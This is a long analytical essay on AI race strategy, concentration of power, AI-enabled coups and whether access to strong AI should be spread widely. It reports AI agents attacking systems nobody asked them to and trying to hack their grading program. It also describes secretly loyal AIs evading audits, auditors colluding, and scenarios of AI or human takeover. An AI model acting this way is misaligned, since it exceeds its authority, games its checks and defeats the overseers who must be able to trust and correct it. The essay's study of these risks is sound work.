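Days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. First, since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

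He still thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense. Models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models are worth studying, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei wants each leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. He also wants companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, though he does not propose to halt training. The companies would need government support because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Finally, the democracies would try to reach an understanding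 with authoritarian governments, to the extent that anyone can verify one.

In terms of the race model, the evaluators matter because rivals who can check each other's precautions can agree to take more of them than they would at equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities raises the risk, which suggests that evaluators should report on precautions and say as little as possible about who is ahead. In practice the two are hard to separate, because an evaluator who reports that a company has started testing for a new dangerous capability also reveals that the company's model may have it.

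The September essay is a large change from January, when Amodei allowed only for "a slight moderation" of the pace. It is still a plan for staying ahead, since he promises that under coordinated pacing the companies would keep their commercial advantage and the United States would keep its lead.

### Alexander's fallback plan

Coxon's resignation raised the question of whether his colleagues should follow him. In *Against SURA*, published in October, the essayist Scott Alexander attacked the view that they should. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". He describes its supporters as believing that a company convinced that alignment is important must stop even if its rivals will not, that its employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that a country should restrict AI even if others keep racing.

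Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he expects it to fail. He thinks that in many of the futures where humanity survives, it relies on a fallback, Plan C. In Vitalik Buterin's summary (*Contra Scott on SURA*, 2026), companies that take alignment seriously would first race to widen their lead over those that don't. When AI was about to become dangerously superintelligent, they would agree to pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They would release it at the last possible moment before the others caught up.

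If the worried companies had already stopped and the worried employees had already left, nobody could do this. Decker (2026) makes an economic version of the argument in *Three Points About AI Safety*. Precautions such as extra monitoring and delays cost money, so only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them, and if the leaders paused, less careful companies would overtake them. He also believes that AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years, which makes quitting now look premature. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says this did not affect his views.

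Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, grants that a pause may well fail and that people should prepare for this, which he calls Alexander's best point. But he doubts that campaigning for companies to stop harms the fallback much, since the same campaign makes politicians and employees take the danger seriously. He also thinks that people who quit and plainly explain why do raise the alarm. Coxon's huge audience is evidence for this. Amodei's essay is weaker evidence, because he published it only a few days after the resignation and gives other reasons for changing his mind.

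The choice is also less stark than Alexander makes it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop its frontier training and say publicly that it will resume if nobody follows. It would move its researchers to alignment and to improving existing products, so it would keep its staff and income. A company that tried this for three months would lose at most three months of its lead, and might find out whether rivals such as Altman and Musk, who both welcomed Amodei's proposal, were sincere about slowing down. Irving admits that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and that companies seldom act on such evidence.

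### Whether both sides can be the good side

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the fallback on moral grounds. He borrows a distinction from one of Alexander's own essays between asymmetric weapons such as honest debate, which work better for people who are right, and symmetric weapons such as violence, which work equally well for anybody. A race to superintelligence is symmetric. Buterin compares Plan C with a crude nationalist call for America to win and finds the same argument in both, despite the difference in tone, that we are the good guys and so should get there first. In many conflicts each side sincerely believes this and has some reason to. If everyone who believed it raced, the result would be the reckless competition that Alexander wants to avoid.

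Alexander answered with analogies, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. He argued that war is evil, but nobody should ask Ukraine to surrender or ask good people to desert its army. Similarly, everyone should give up nuclear weapons by treaty, but a country should not disarm alone while its enemies keep theirs. He repeated that he wants a mutual pause first and, failing that, a pause among the most careful companies.

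Pace replies with analogies of his own. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second militia arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should then reward the second militia or arrest it too. In another, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than those at the company already building one.

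The two sets of analogies differ in whether the better side's weapon threatens everyone. Ukraine's army does not endanger the world by fighting, and a country can keep a nuclear missile for decades without launching it, but Plan C ends with the launch of a superintelligence. If a careful company's superintelligence is nearly as likely to kill everyone as a reckless company's, Pace's militia is the better comparison. If the careful company can reduce the danger to a few per cent, Alexander's examples fit better, although outsiders would still have good reason to ask who gave the company permission.

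### How much time a lead buys

The fallback works only if the careful companies still have a lead when the dangerous moment comes. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique, argues that Anthropic is in effect already following a version of Plan C and will probably have less than a month to spend. The rates of safety progress that Bostrom assumes once researchers have an AGI to study give some idea of what a month could achieve. If the risk starts at 50%, they imply:

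| Time spent on safety | Risk at release |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 45% |
| 6 months | 33% |
| 1 year | 28% |
| 2 years | 25% |

On Bostrom's figures, a one-month lead removes only about a tenth of the danger, while the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain removes almost half. Only coordination is likely to provide that much time. The rates behind these figures are Bostrom's guesses, and a month could remove far more of the danger if AI did the alignment research at many times human speed. But a company would then have to trust work by the kind of system it was trying to make safe.

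Racing for the lead can also lose more time than it gains. If a careful company's work brings dangerous AI six months closer for everybody and leaves that company one month ahead, the world has five months less to prepare. This is why Mowshowitz objects to advancing capabilities, even when a careful company does it. The objection is weaker if rivals would have made the same discoveries at almost the same time, as Amodei believes, but then the lead will be short.

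To release its system at the last possible moment, the company also has to know how close its rivals are, and they may be hiding how far they have got. If it overestimates their progress, it will release a dangerous system early, and if it underestimates their progress, it will lose the race. The employees making this judgement would be in a hurry and would have a strong interest in being first.

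### Who decides which developer is careful

Each company now judges for itself how careful it is. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Amodei runs the company that is winning. Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published his essay, and a slower race would protect the company's position. Karpf can accept that Amodei's concern is genuine and still want somebody else to set the pace.

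CA23 is very critical of Anthropic but grants that its models misbehave less in ordinary use than OpenAI's and that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. These are reasons to think Anthropic is more careful than its main rival, but they do not show that it is careful enough to build a superintelligence, and Hubinger's admission that it had no plan yet suggests that it is not.

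Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says he is unsure whether it is moral to build a deadly technology because one can do it more safely than others. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice, and he faults Amodei for not doing so. When a television interviewer asked in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei replied that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately. A company that says it races only because it has no choice should at least be blunt about the danger, since frightened voters and governments are the most likely to give it another choice.

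Embedded evaluators would help because they could confirm that a company had kept its promises, so the public would no longer have to take the company's word for what it does. Somebody else would still have to decide whether those promises were strict enough and whether the company should be building the system at all.

### How the plan creates a single holder

Under Plan C, the careful company still has to deal with its rivals after it releases an aligned superintelligence. They are only weeks behind and will soon have unsafe systems of their own unless something stops them. The released system would have to defend the world against those systems or prevent the rivals from finishing them. CA23 describes the last stage of Anthropic's apparent strategy as a gamble on a "pivotal act", a single action drastic enough to end the danger from everyone else. A company able to stop its competitors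 this way could probably do the same to governments.

Amodei sees part of this problem. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his January essay, where he ranks AI companies as the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments because they control data centres and expertise and can influence millions of users. He also warns that the tools democracies need against autocracies could create tyranny at home. But a plan that depends on one careful developer being far ahead increases this danger the more it succeeds.

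It can also make the race itself less safe. Rivals who expect the winner to rule over them have good reason to treat its success as a disaster, which in the model means an enmity close to 1. For five teams that know nothing of one another's capability, with µ at 2, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. A leader that credibly promised to share control and benefits with its rivals might therefore gain more safety than by pulling further ahead.

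Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects. If all the teams merged into one, it would have nobody to race against and so, in their model, would take every precaution. A monopoly is the safest arrangement in the model because the model includes only the danger that the AI will fail, not the harm its owner could do with an AI that works.

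## The case against one lab or government holding the strongest system

A superintelligence that obeys its owner is only as safe as the owner, who could order it to take over the state. Researchers call this danger "power concentration", meaning that a very small group gains control of a country or the world.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse an order. In 1973 the American attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line dismissed him, but the resignations turned much of the public against Nixon. Authoritarian governments have gone to great lengths to prevent such disobedience. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), Barak recalls that one per cent of East Germans served as informants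 on top of the full-time secret police, and that the KGB repeatedly purged its own ranks to keep them loyal.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could free rulers from their dependence on other people. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could afford to run between one million and ten billion copies of a system that used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. Since the copies would work around the clock, they would equal between about five million and 50 billion full-time workers. By comparison, about 20 million people worldwide work in research and development.

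Whether such a workforce would help anyone seize power depends on whom it obeys and who else has one.

### Loyal machines and exclusive access

The leaders of an institution might make its AI loyal to themselves. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, an army buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict, so the robots obey some illegal orders. In another scenario, a popular president replaces civil servants throughout the government with AI that puts presidential directives first. Some officials resign in protest, but this hardly hinders the president, who wanted to replace them anyway.

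Davidson and colleagues expect public pressure to train AI to obey the law, but this safeguard could fail. An AI may not know what the law requires when a president and a court disagree about it. A plotter could also use another AI to find a legal loophole that human soldiers would dismiss but an AI that reads the law literally would accept.

A hidden loyalty would be harder to guard against. An AI could appear to serve an army or a ministry while secretly working for someone else, most plausibly a senior executive at the company that made it. Davidson and colleagues fear that once AI does most of the work of building its successors, such a loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach the armed forces without anyone noticing. When they wrote in April 2025, models could deceive people only in basic ways that were easy to discover, and auditing might improve as fast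 as deception does. In an experiment they cite, auditors who could examine a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. This is good evidence that audits can work, but it also suggests that a company could defeat an audit by withholding its training data.

A few people might also gain exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. By April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge, and rising costs or a government takeover could leave fewer companies at the frontier. Access may narrow inside each company as well. A company has good reason to keep a model that can design weapons away from the public and most of its staff, so that terrorists can't use it, but its chief executive could insist on an exemption, and a head of state could demand one on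 grounds of national security. These precautions can therefore increase the danger from insiders. Once AI can do AI research, most of the human researchers who now need the best models will no longer have a reason to use them.

Each of these dangers makes the others worse. An executive whose AI staff answer only to him has no human colleagues who might object if he built a hidden loyalty into a system. A president with exclusive access to the best AI could ask it for advice on getting loyal systems into the army. A secretly loyal AI could save its best work for its master and give his opponents poor advice.

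Davidson and colleagues combine all three in a story about a government project that centralises American AI development in 2030. Its director gradually replaces the researchers with AI that obeys only him. Outside testers, whose own tools are much weaker, find nothing wrong with the systems he supplies to the armed forces. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, the director sends the army's robots to surround the White House.

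### How a coup could happen

A head of state could use an army's robots to seize power without any hidden loyalty if they openly put his orders first. People with far better hacking tools than everyone else could also break into robots that were loyal to the state, disabling some and taking over the rest. This might work even against varied equipment if AI from a single company had designed most of it in a hurry, because the same flaws might appear throughout.

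A plotter would need to control only part of the army. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small groups can succeed if the rest of the army does not intervene. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups have been rare in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. The claim by Davidson and colleagues that an established democracy could fall to a military coup depends largely on machines replacing enough of those soldiers.

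A company could also build its own army. In another scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a company automates its research and then the rest of its work, raises trillions of dollars, and fills a huge network of factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make thousands of small drones and uses the drones against military and government leaders. Davidson and colleagues consider this more plausible than a chief executive setting out to build a secret army from the start, because the factories would have a legitimate purpose until the last moment and competition lawsuits often take years.

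Some coups would not need robots. A head of state with exclusive access to an AI strategist could win elections by landslides, stage a cyberattack, blame it on a foreign power and use the emergency to dissolve the legislature. Or officers could hack an AI adviser that the whole army relied on and have it tell every commander that their coup already had broad support. Coups often succeed because people expect them to. AI may be able to help with plots like these years before it can replace soldiers.

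Davidson and colleagues think that a coup could happen even if several companies had equally good AI, but that the risk is highest when one company is far ahead. The armed forces would then depend on a single supplier, and nobody else would have the expertise to check its work.

### Depending on one company's AI

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) explains how a state could come to depend on one company without anyone planning a coup. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already use it to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Auditors may need it to spot fraud that is too fast and subtle for people to follow, and readers may need it to filter out propaganda. Eventually every country's armed forces would rely on AI for protection against everyone else's AI.

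This reliance is less dangerous while several companies sell AI of similar quality, because customers can use one company's system to check another's. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But in an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. Other companies' systems and human institutions might then be too weak to guard against the leader's system, so that, in Cotra's example, people would have to rely entirely on Anthropic's Claude for protection against Claude itself.

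She writes that if that AI obeyed the company's chief executive rather than the government's chain of command, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the whole American government. The company might also keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that could threaten the US armed forces.

One reader replied to Cotra that governments are more likely to nationalise the leading companies, at least in part, and to decide what values the AI should have and when to release it. This is a serious objection, since for now a government can send police into a company's offices and data centres. But nationalisation would give the same power to a few officials instead of a few executives. And a government can step in only if it finds out in time what the company has built.

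### Models the public never sees

The most powerful models may spend months inside a company before anyone else learns what they can do. Researchers use the term internal deployment for a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before or without releasing them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. OpenAI also finished Voice Engine in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024. The company Safe Superintelligence has said that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so it will probably keep every earlier model to itself.

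Companies now have to sell access to their models to make money. Stix and colleagues expect this to change once AI can replace AI researchers, because a company might then gain more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. Keeping the model private would also prevent competitors from using it. The public could therefore stop seeing the best systems just as their power became most important.

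A model used only inside a company may also have weaker safeguards than a public one. Developers make "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with every request, even harmful ones. They also have less reason to worry about their reputation when customers aren't using the model. A company might give all its employees, some teams, or only its leaders access to a new model. If only the leaders have access, fewer people can misuse the model, but misuse is also less likely to be noticed.

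Stix and colleagues warn that an employee who could change a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each user's request, might tell it to always act in that employee's interest. They cite reports that Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at one point had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seems to have confirmed the reports. Grok was a public product, so its users could discover the bias. If only a handful of executives had used it, outsiders would probably never have found out.

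Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is conjecture, because companies publish little about how they use their own models. METR's investigation at Anthropic has since given outsiders a better view of one company, but only with Anthropic's permission and with most of the key evidence redacted.

### When the government holds the system

A government with the strongest AI would be more dangerous than a company in some ways, because it already has police, prisons and the legal right to use force. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Barak imagines a tax agency that replaces its whole staff with AI. Its leaders could then investigate their political enemies on a large scale without fear of leaks or resignations. Barak thinks that current models can already do much of the agency's work, or soon will, so this danger doesn't require robots or superintelligence.

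Somebody could use AI systems to target political opponents with audits even if every system behaved well. Each system might carry out its audit fairly and correctly without any information showing that somebody chose the target for political reasons. A human official may notice from the news that all the targets belong to the opposition, but an AI model usually has only the information in its current task.

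Existing law may be a poor defence. Davidson and colleagues note that governments often lack the staff to use their powers fully, and cheap AI labour would remove that limit. In his essay for Windows on Theory, Barak adds that the laws meant to restrain governments were not written for AI that can identify people from supposedly anonymous data. He also notes that legislatures and courts have been slower than the executive to adopt AI, so they may not be able to keep up with what the executive does.

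Barak disagrees with Davidson and colleagues about how much an AI should resist the people using it. Davidson and colleagues want military AI to refuse some orders even when a commander insists that they are legal, because it would replace soldiers who would have refused them. Barak would not want an "AI Snowden" that decides for itself to leak secrets, and considers it undemocratic for companies to design one. He prefers outside oversight of how governments use AI. A perfectly obedient AI army makes a coup easier, but letting AI overrule elected leaders gives it power that voters did not grant.

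The American government's dealings with AI companies in early 2026 were a small, early example of this conflict. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) cites a New York Times story that talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon collapsed after Anthropic insisted on safeguards against mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI did make a deal with the Pentagon. Barak, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, wrote that its contract rules out domestic mass surveillance, including analysis of data about Americans that is for sale. It does not rule out mass surveillance of foreigners. He thought it too soon to declare victory, since abuse is much harder to detect in classified work and the outcome will depend on how well the safeguards work in practice.

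A supplier can impose such limits only while the government needs its cooperation. A government that dislikes one company's conditions can look for a more accommodating company, and a government that owned the strongest system would not need any company's agreement.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose control of their country even if nobody tried to seize it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have a practical reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. As AI takes over this work, that reason weakens.

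States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes often become less accountable to their citizens, and Davidson and colleagues expect a similar effect if governments get most of their revenue from AI companies. If AI also replaced the police and the army, a government would have less to fear from protests. People could still vote, but they would have lost the strikes, tax revolts and mutinies that have often forced rulers to respect election results.

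Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. People might grow richer for years while their share of wealth and influence shrank, and only later be unable to get what they need. The losses would reinforce one another. Companies run by AI could use their profits to lobby for favourable laws and influence what people read and watch. With less money and less reliable information, the public would find it harder to object. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction. For example, industries that no longer served people might outbid them for land and energy, and people would no longer have the power to change the rules.

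Alignment may not prevent any of this. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that even if AI follows the wishes of particular people or groups, civilisation could head towards outcomes that nobody wants, such as growth for its own sake. For instance, a company might want to keep its human managers but lose customers to a rival that replaced its managers with AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like this one for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their power. The objection has some force, because people losing their jobs and influence might vote for a ban long before they became powerless. Sanders and Casar have already proposed one. But a backlash is less likely while people are getting richer, and by the time their lives get worse they might have little influence left.

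Unlike a coup, a gradual loss of influence does not require one company or government to be ahead. Breaking up the leading laboratory would not stop it, and fiercer competition might speed it up. It is therefore a reason to worry about any society that no longer needs its people, but only a weak argument against one lab or government holding the strongest system.

### Whether people would lose their lives or only their freedom

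A person who used AI to seize power might rule for a very long time, though he would not necessarily kill many people. Dictatorships have usually ended because the dictator died, lost a war or lost the support of his followers. Davidson and colleagues think an AI-enabled ruler could replace even his closest allies with machines and leave behind AI that kept pursuing his goals after his death. If his country was far enough ahead in AI, he might also gain control of the rest of the world, which would make his rule an existential catastrophe.

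Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) that a takeover by humans might be even worse than one by AI. The paper is a rough research note, and he only leans towards this conclusion. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from behaving badly when nobody is watching. Developers, by contrast, try to reward AI only for good behaviour, and can monitor it much more closely than society can monitor people. Davidson considered the models of early 2025 kinder, more patient and more honest than most humans.

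But an AI that seizes power would not be a typical AI, and we know much less about what future AI will value than about what people value. In a simple example where higher scores mean better values, human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while possible AI scores follow one with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. If only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the average human usurper would score −2.4 and the average AI usurper −3.6, even though AI has better values on average.

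Davidson thinks this picture judges AI too harshly. Whether an AI takes over may depend more on its willingness to accept human control than on how good its aims are. An AI that cared about human welfare might seize power because it thought it could do more good that way. Human usurpers are likely to be unusually ruthless and self-obsessed, and some would enjoy cruelty or want revenge, motives that an AI with strange goals would lack. Davidson also expects a superintelligent AI to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, though the ruler could avoid them by taking an AI's advice.

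He acknowledges a weakness in his argument, which is that kindness may become a smaller part of AI training. Developers increasingly train models on tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing software, and this rewards whatever gets a high mark. His worry seems justified by the agents that alarmed Amodei in September, which tried to hack the program grading their work.

When Davidson posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, a commenter objected that an AI takeover is much more likely to end in extinction, because almost no competent person wants everybody dead, whereas an AI that had escaped its developers' control could have almost any goal. Another commenter answered that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, but if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with a machine he preferred, he might have killed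 more than 95% of humanity.

The commenter who had raised extinction replied that people mostly want things from other people, whether love or submission, and doubted that machines would satisfy them. The commenter added that survivors of a human tyranny might one day recover, while extinction is permanent. This is the strongest reason to prefer a human takeover, but it is much weaker if the tyrant's AI can suppress every revolt forever.

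The comparison matters for alignment research, which could do harm if it gave a tyrant an obedient superintelligence. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that such research makes the most difference when alignment narrowly succeeds or fails. A nearly aligned AI would be more likely to keep some human values, so an AI takeover in those cases might be less terrible than people usually imagine.

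A human coup carried out with AI could also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotter has to trust the AI and cannot easily use people to control it. Davidson and colleagues accept that the AI might turn on the new ruler after the coup, when the ruler might already have replaced every soldier and official able to stop it.

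## The case for spreading access widely

If one person with an army of obedient machines could overpower a country, one remedy is to give everyone else strong AI too. OpenAI began with this idea. Its founders announced the organization in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that would publish its research and share any patents. Donors including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business committed $1 billion. OpenAI's launch statement (2015) said that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and distributed as broadly and evenly as possible.

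### OpenAI's founding argument

Musk and Altman explained their reasoning in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Scott Alexander quotes in *Should AI Be Open?*, his reply on Slate Star Codex the same month. Levy asked whether giving AI away would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and together can contain the bad ones, and that "many, many AIs" would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it malfunctioned or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence one day, and said it would be open source so that everyone could use it, not only a company like Google.

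The founders may have made wide distribution conditional on safety. In the copy of their statement that Conn (2015) reposted on launch day in *OpenAI Announced*, they want AI distributed as broadly "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words. The word "safely" is missing from the copy now on OpenAI's website and from the passage Alexander quoted. The difference is important because Alexander feared that nobody could safely distribute an AI powerful enough to matter.

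### Alexander's reply

Alexander imagines a group of people in 1920 who fear that one country will corner the world's uranium and use atomic bombs to rule everyone else. They invent a bomb that needs no uranium, only parts from a Model T car, and send the instructions to every household. This ends the monopoly, but a small mistake in building the bomb destroys half the planet, and within a week such mistakes have destroyed both hemispheres.

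The comparison holds only if AI is hard to control, and Alexander thought Musk and Altman had skipped that problem. They discussed who would "use" a superintelligence as if it were a household appliance. He would be delighted to learn that Dr. Evil could control one, because that would mean somebody had solved the harder problem. He feared Dr. Amoral, who means no harm but wants to finish first. If a careful Dr. Good discovers how to build a superintelligence and publishes the discovery, but holds off for years of testing, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the machine on without the tests, so the least careful person determines how soon superintelligence arrives.

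Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly, because many people would then own systems of similar strength and have time to adjust them. He doubted that AI would improve slowly, citing earlier cases of sudden acceleration. Evolution took twenty million years to get from horned cattle to hominids with spears, but humans had nuclear weapons only tens of thousands of years later. Inventors needed most of history to build a vehicle as fast as a person, and then four years to build one twice as fast. If AI made a similar jump, hardly any time would pass between the first useful system and one that nobody could meaningfully own.

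Alexander's example of such a jump was an AI as clever as a cow on 1 January that had proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February and begun building a ring around the sun. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but this followed more than a decade of improvement in which several companies kept close to one another. So far, progress has been nearer to what Altman assumed, though that may change if AI takes over the research that improves it. People can also use today's systems, but some agents have tried to hack the program grading them, which suggests that Alexander was right to worry about control.

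Alexander also doubted that a monopoly would be so terrible. He noted that Microsoft dominated personal computers, yet Apple and Google outcompeted it. He also expected a government to act against any company that became, say, a quarter as powerful as itself. He thought the company could escape only if its AI improved too quickly for officials to respond, and in that case giving everyone AI would not help either. This argument assumes that officials know how capable the company's AI is. A laboratory that used its best models only internally could gain on the government gradually, without officials noticing. Alexander thought a secret takeover by Google would be bad, but not on the same scale as extinction. Someone who expects an AI-backed tyranny to last forever would see a much smaller difference between the two.

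### Who argues for it now

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, makes the broadest case for wide access in *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026). He contrasts a "Singleton" world, in which the most trustworthy people happen to build a perfect superintelligence first, with a "Plural" world of many competing systems that almost everyone can use. He admits that the plural world will have accidents and malicious use. But he thinks plural societies have done the most for human freedom and well-being, while concentrated power caused some of the last century's worst catastrophes. He also thinks fear of runaway AI rests mainly on thought experiments, so those who would restrict access bear the burden of proof.

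Naam's historical evidence is good on tyranny but weaker on technology. The printing press and the mobile phone improved life despite their misuse, but neither could have wiped out humanity. Nuclear weapons might have, and governments did not leave them to the open market. Naam partly accepts this. In a November interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he said he would change his mind if he believed an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. His disagreement with MIRI is therefore mostly about whether a model could pose that risk.

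Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and moved to the United States at age three. He suggests that people with family memories of dictatorship tend to fear concentrated power more than dispersed power. He spent thirteen years at Microsoft and invests in clean technology. He has a less obvious commercial stake in the question than Altman, who runs a company that sells access to AI.

Altman told the podcaster David Senra in August 2026 that he feared a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everyone else without a say. He added that fear of runaway AI might lead to this, because frightened people would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). Wheatley reads the remark as a dig at Amodei, who runs OpenAI's main rival and favours more regulation. Altman's warning also suits his business,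 since OpenAI would lose customers under tighter limits on who may use AI.

Sam Altman's views have shifted over the years. He told Tucker Carlson that he "used to worry a lot" about concentrated power but had come to expect AI to raise everybody's abilities (The Singju Post, *Transcript OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's interview on Tucker Carlson Show*). By September 2026 he again ranked it, alongside loss of control, as one of the two biggest risks (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*). In October he told employees about three plans the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals need (The Information, *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*). Altman opposes this kind of ending, and in an interview around the end of that month he argued against having a single superintelligence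 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

But he no longer thinks spreading AI is enough. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, posted on 30 November, he and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. They also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which the 2015 plan did not include.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the decentralised Ethereum network, thinks all of humanity should share AI if it turns out to be "only" as important as the industrial revolution. Otherwise a small group in one country could decide who gets to be a first-class citizen of the new world. For this reason he sympathises with open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere. Since 2023 he has also promoted "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines and secure software. If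 that worked, people could share powerful tools more widely without giving attackers an advantage. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his views, and he takes seriously the possibility that AI could soon be able to destroy the world.

### How wide access could protect people

Altman's original argument was that rivals would check one another. In his essay for Windows on Theory, Barak restates it in terms of computing power. A much cleverer player can predict an opponent's strategy and use moves the opponent does not know exist. If more computing power makes AI cleverer, and well-meaning people control most of it, their systems should usually outwit a criminal's. Naam wants developers to go further and use their AI to check one another's systems. This requires an auditor nearly as capable as the system it examines, and the two must not collude. Barak thinks current models would not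 collude, because they do not seem to pursue hidden aims they could share.

A world with many systems might also survive a failure that would ruin a world with one. Suppose five companies each hold a superintelligence with an independent 10% chance of going badly wrong. If one safe system can contain the rest, disaster requires all five to fail, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If a single failed system can kill everyone, the chance of disaster is 41%, about four times the risk of relying on one system. Companies that train AI in similar ways would probably make similar mistakes, which would bring both figures closer to 10%. Naam has the first case in mind, but Rod Deyo was thinking of the second when he commented on Naam's July essay and compared a diversity of AI models to a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

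Wide access would also help people defend their computer systems. Barak points out that software companies make money from new features, while security flaws often hurt other people, so companies invest too little in fixing them. Many hospitals and city halls cannot afford a full-time security team. AI agents could install their updates and watch their networks around the clock, but only if these organisations can use good models. Attackers would get better tools as well, and the balance between attack and defence may differ between computer security and biology.

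Wide access could also help people monitor a government that uses AI. A ministry can hide wrongdoing among so many documents that human investigators may never finish reading them, but an AI could. Barak adds that officials could let a monitoring AI read classified files and then erase its memory, which they could never do with a human inspector. He wants courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong models for this work. They would also need access to the documents. A newspaper with an excellent model but no right to see the tax agency's records could not discover that the agency was choosing its targets for political reasons.

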